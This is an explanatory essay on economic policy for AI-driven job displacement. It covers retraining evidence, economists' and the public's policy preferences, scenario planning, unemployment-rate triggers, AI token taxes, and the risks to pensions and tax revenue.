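The results differ partly because Jacobs and Canedy measured how routine a job's tasks are, which suits older kinds of automation, while the other team measured exposure to AI. The second study is also more convincing about earnings because it compared trainees with other job-seekers, although matching can't fully account for the motivation of people who choose to train. In an earlier version, Lahey, Hyman and colleagues (2025) found that the gains came mostly from the years when workers were scarcest. Employers may be much less willing to hire retrained people when AI is displacing workers everywhere.

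Even at the higher figure, whether retraining pays off depends on when AI arrives. A gain of $3,000 a quarter is $12,000 a year, so a $6,000 course pays for itself in six months. A two-year course that costs $25,000 a year takes just over four years after graduation, without counting the wages lost while studying, and it loses money if AI takes over the new occupation before then.

### What economists and the public support

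Karger and colleagues asked their survey participants about six policies. The table lists the four that would directly support workers, with the median economist's forecast of each one's effects by 2030.

| Policy | Economists in favour | Public in favour | Effect on annual growth | Effect on participation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining: up to $25,000 a year for two years | 71.8% | 78.5% | +0.1 points | +0.5 points |
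| Unemployment insurance: 75% of salary for up to 18 months | 62.3% | 64.0% | None | None |
| Basic income: $1,000 a month for every adult | 37.4% | 47.9% | None | −2 points |
| Job guarantee: at least $15 an hour | 13.7% | 57.1% | None | +1 to +2 points |

The public liked both targeted and broad measures, while economists mostly liked the targeted ones. The economists' predictions of each policy's effects don't explain their choices. They expected the job guarantee to raise labor force participation more than any other policy, yet few supported it. Most supported better unemployment insurance despite expecting it to have no effect on growth or participation, some because it would make people's lives more stable. Cost helps explain their doubts about a basic income, which would cost about $3.2 trillion a year for 270 million adults, or more than a tenth of GDP. The version in the survey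 relied on a 15% tax on goods and services.

The economists' confidence in retraining is hard to reconcile with the trials. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expected retraining to raise labor force participation by one percentage point, or 2.7 million people. That would offset almost half of the difference between the slow and rapid scenarios in 2030.

The survey asked about support for policies without specifying how fast AI would progress. Respondents who opposed a basic income might therefore support one in a world where machines do most work, and some respondents thought rapid progress would make one inevitable. Several economists also doubted that policies for workers could keep up with automation if progress were rapid.

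### A training budget for two futures

The same survey shows what goes wrong when a government plans for the average. Economists expected a participation rate of 61.5% in 2030 if AI progress is slow and 59.3% if it is rapid:

1. The difference is 2.2 percentage points, and 2.2% of 270 million adults is about 5.9 million people.
2. Two years of training at $25,000 a year costs $50,000 a person, or about $297 billion for all of them.
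3. Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance, and 14% of $297 billion is about $42 billion.

If progress is rapid, the average budget of $42 billion pays to train about 830,000 people and leaves more than 5 million without training. If progress is slow, nobody in this example needs the money. The average would be the right amount only if about one-seventh of the displacement happened, which is not a possible outcome in this example.

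With only these two outcomes, the government should usually reserve all of the money or none. Suppose it loses 10 cents on every reserved dollar it doesn't need, because it has to cancel contracts with colleges. The expected loss is then 8.6 cents per reserved dollar (0.86 × 10 cents). Suppose also that each dollar missing in the rapid scenario causes $2 of harm beyond the dollar itself. Reserving that dollar prevents 28 cents of expected harm (0.14 × $2), so the government should reserve the full $297 billion. But if unused money is wasted entirely, the expected loss is 86 cents per reserved dollar, and the government should reserve nothing.

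A better approach is to pass a law that pays for training only when people lose their jobs. It would cost nothing if the job losses didn't happen and $297 billion if they did, and a long-term budget could reasonably list $42 billion as the expected cost. Colleges would still need to be able to expand, because training 5.9 million people at the 2016 rate of 175,000 a year would take 34 years.

The example is simplified in several ways:

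- It assumes that everyone who leaves the labour force wants two years of training, although some will retire or look after children.
- It leaves out people who lose their jobs and keep looking for work.
- It treats the whole difference between the scenarios as an effect of AI, and ignores the moderate scenario, which economists considered the most likely.
- It assumes that there will be jobs to train for, which is most doubtful when progress is rapid.

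The moderate scenario matters a lot to the expected cost. The economists' overall participation forecast for 2030 was 61.0%, half a percentage point lower than in the slow scenario. On the same assumptions, that difference represents 1.35 million people and $67.5 billion, so the expected cost is well above $42 billion.

### Scenario planning

The economist Anton Korinek has argued since 2023 that governments should stop planning around a single forecast. His article *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future* (2023) compares the problem to investing, where people who don't know which shares will do well buy several kinds. It describes three futures. In the first, AI raises productivity and displaced workers move to better jobs. In the second, AI becomes able to do all human work within twenty years, and in the third within five.

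Korinek gave each future more than a 10% chance, and repeated that judgement in JVI's October 2024 slides, *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI*. The twenty-year case is labelled the baseline, although it is a more demanding version of what the White House had called very unlikely.

Under this method, officials work out how each existing institution, such as a pension fund or a benefit system, would perform in every scenario. They repair whatever would fail, and a team of experts regularly updates the scenarios' probabilities as evidence arrives. In the model behind Korinek's scenarios, wages rise at first in all three and collapse only as machines come close to doing all work. A government that took rising wages as a sign of safety would therefore get very little warning.

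The International Monetary Fund tried the approach in December 2025 at a workshop that Korinek helped organise. About 50 people worked through two scenarios (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026, *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*). In both, AI could do a wide range of cognitive and manual tasks by the early 2030s, but adoption was slow and uneven in one and very fast in the other. Participants first worked out what would happen if policies stayed the same, then discussed how governments should respond. They concluded that no single AI future is safe to assume, and that benefits should depend less on having a job.

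The exercise tested policies well against different speeds of adoption. But it assumed rapid technical progress throughout, so it could not show which policies would waste money if AI progress stalls. A finance ministry would need to add that scenario.

Some measures are worth taking in every scenario. Anthropic (2026), in an economic policy framework published in June, recommends more timely statistics on AI and employment, and modern computer systems for unemployment insurance. During the pandemic, many states' old systems took months to deliver emergency benefits and paid out billions of dollars improperly. Anthropic also favours easier entry to licensed occupations, as the White House did in 2016. About a quarter of American workers need a licence or certificate, and looser rules would help displaced workers whether they lost their jobs to AI or to an ordinary recession.

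The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* makes a similar case for relying on unemployment insurance, which already exists in all 50 states and can respond to any kind of shock. But the system has gaps that upgrading its computers won't fix. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* reports that claims in 2026 have not risen along with unemployment. New graduates, who have caused the most concern so far, usually can't claim benefits.

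### Policies with triggers

A government can also write its response in advance and tie it to a statistic. Anthropic proposes three tiers, based mainly on the unemployment rate. At about 5%, the government would offer wage insurance and training grants and open investment accounts for the public. At about 10%, it would extend unemployment benefits and help industries that are losing jobs, and Anthropic would support rules to slow displacement. If unemployment rose above its historical peaks, the government would consider new taxes and perhaps a basic income. Anthropic sells the technology and would pay some of those taxes, so it has a financial interest in when the tiers take effect.

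A trigger based on the unemployment rate can miss people who have stopped looking for work. In the rapid scenario for 2030, the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected unemployment of only 6%, which would not set off the second tier. But they also expected participation of 59.3%, so about 7 million fewer people would have jobs than in the slow scenario. If everyone who had left the labour force were still looking for work, the unemployment rate would be about 9.4%. Anthropic also recommends watching participation, but a trigger based on the share of adults in work would capture both unemployment and departures from the labour force.

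Existing triggers also tend to act late. Since 1970 a federal programme has automatically extended benefits in states with high unemployment, but Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions as well. A more sensitive trigger would act sooner but raise more false alarms. For unemployment benefits a false alarm does little damage, because people who lose their jobs in an ordinary recession need the money too. False alarms are a bigger problem for a rule that slows AI adoption. When American unemployment reached 10% in 2009, for example, restricting a useful technology would not have helped.

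Some proposals avoid this problem by requiring that AI caused the losses. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, September 2026) reports on a House bill that would tax AI companies if AI causes mass unemployment, and spend the money on jobs. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, that a model reads or writes.) After nearly four years of data, researchers still disagree about how much of the decline in young people's employment AI has caused, so a law that depends on their agreement could take effect years too late.

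A tax on tokens is also hard to set at a sensible level. According to Barhoumi and colleagues, the price of using some leading models has fallen by over 99%. A tax of $1 per million tokens adds 10% to a price of $10, but if the price drops to 10 cents, the same tax is ten times the price. A tax on revenue would not have this problem.

### How long governments can wait

Each year a government waits, it gets clearer evidence about which policies are necessary, but waiting is useful only if there is still time to act on that evidence. If a benefit system takes four years to build and the data give two years' warning, the government has to start building before the warning comes. It can wait for the warning before starting on a measure that takes six months to pass and deliver.

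The part of a policy that takes longest to set up is often cheap. Korinek suggests small basic incomes that a government could increase later. Paying every American adult $10 a month would cost about $32 billion a year, a hundredth of the cost of paying $1,000 a month, and would create a tested system for paying everyone. Whether this is worth the money is debatable, since a register of adults and their bank details would provide much of the same benefit for less.

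The investment accounts in Anthropic's first tier also have to start early, because their returns take time to compound. At a return of 5% a year after inflation, $1,000 grows to about $2,650 in twenty years but only $1,280 in five. The accounts would therefore help most if human-level AI comes late. The federal government has already created such accounts for newborn children, who won't be adults until the 2040s.

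Schools can't wait for a reliable forecast. A child who starts school at five in 2026 will turn 18 in 2039 and 65 in 2086, so almost any date for human-level AI falls within that child's education or career. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) lists the value of education among the questions governments will face as labour becomes less important.

For older students, the uncertainty favours shorter courses, though choosing one can mean earning less over a career. Suppose a four-year degree costs $160,000, including lost wages, and raises pay by $16,000 a year, while a one-year course costs $40,000 and raises pay by $8,000 a year. Both students start in 2026. If AI wipes out the extra pay in 2035, the degree student has lost $80,000 and the short-course student has gained $24,000. If the extra pay lasts until 2060, they gain $320,000 and $224,000 respectively. A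 government that pushed everyone into short courses would do well in the first case but leave people poorer in the second. It could instead make returning to study easier, which is useful in both cases.

The 2016 plan shows the risk of guessing which skills will last. It described computer science as especially relevant to an economy with more AI, but programming is now among the things AI does best.

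Pensions and taxes depend on both the size of national income and the share that goes to workers. A tax on wages, for example, pays for most of American Social Security. The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey expected rapid AI progress to reduce workers' share but make the economy much larger. On their figures for 2050, workers would earn $24.6 trillion in the rapid scenario (45% of $54.7 trillion) and $21.9 trillion in the overall forecast (50% of $43.7 trillion), so the tax base for pensions would be about 13% larger in the rapid scenario.

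The danger is that labour's share falls without the growth. If workers got 45% of the smaller economy, they would earn $19.7 trillion, 10% less than in the overall forecast. This outcome is most likely where AI replaces workers but costs almost as much as they did, or where the profits go abroad. Barhoumi and colleagues expect the loss of tax revenue to be worst in countries that buy AI services rather than produce them.

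General tax revenue is also at risk, because governments usually tax wages more heavily than profits and investment income. If the average tax rate is 25% on wages and 15% on capital income, moving 5% of GDP from workers to owners reduces revenue by 0.5% of GDP. Barhoumi and colleagues recommend taxing individuals' capital income more effectively and advise against blunt "robot taxes", which discourage useful investment. In 2016, the White House also proposed higher taxes on capital, including a top rate of 28% on capital gains. A consumption tax is less sensitive to AI than taxes on wages or capital, because people pay it whether their income comes from wages or shares, but it takes a larger share of poor households' income.

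### The risks of overreacting and of doing too little

People who favour planning for gradual change can point out that precautions sometimes cause the harm they are meant to prevent. The economists expected a basic income to lower labour force participation by 2 percentage points, almost as much as the 2.2-point difference they expected between slow and rapid AI progress. Introducing one now as insurance would cause that decline however fast AI progresses, although people who leave work with an income are better off than people who lose their jobs without one. Tax credits for firms that keep their staff can also prop up unproductive businesses.

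The current data also give little reason for emergency spending. In Senate testimony, Palagashvili cited the conclusion of a July 2026 Federal Reserve note that the available indicators fit a boom in building AI better than the start of widespread job losses. The usual reply is that governments can prepare without spending much. Evermore (2026), in *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't*, argues that they can start repairing the support unemployed people rely on without knowing the scale or pace of displacement. This reply works well for unemployment insurance but poorly for a basic income or a job guarantee, which are expensive from the first day unless they start very small.

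The past ten years support the charge of complacency. Officials identified most of the weaknesses in unemployment insurance in 2016, and a forecast of late arrival gave governments time to fix them, but they mostly didn't. In May 2026, *Congress Is Doing Little to Prepare for Potential A.I. Job Losses* (Casselman, 2026) reported that economists agree the safety net is still not ready for a large shock. Most states offer up to 26 weeks of benefits, and the system is unlikely to cover many of the workers most at risk from AI.

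Congress is now gathering information. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* counts six bills between March 2025 and March 2026 that deal directly with AI's effects on workers. They would mostly collect better data, including on layoffs due to AI, and pay for training and pilot projects. One would set up a commission on the future economy. GovAI doubts that pilots, grants and tax credits could expand quickly enough if AI's effects are faster or more severe than those of earlier technologies, and recommends policies that can expand as the damage grows.

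Defenders of a gradual approach reply that governments act quickly once a crisis is obvious. In March 2020, Congress passed a large expansion of unemployment benefits within weeks of the first lockdowns, but the states' computer systems then caused long delays. Legislators can't build a payment system in the few weeks it takes them to decide on the size of a benefit in an emergency.
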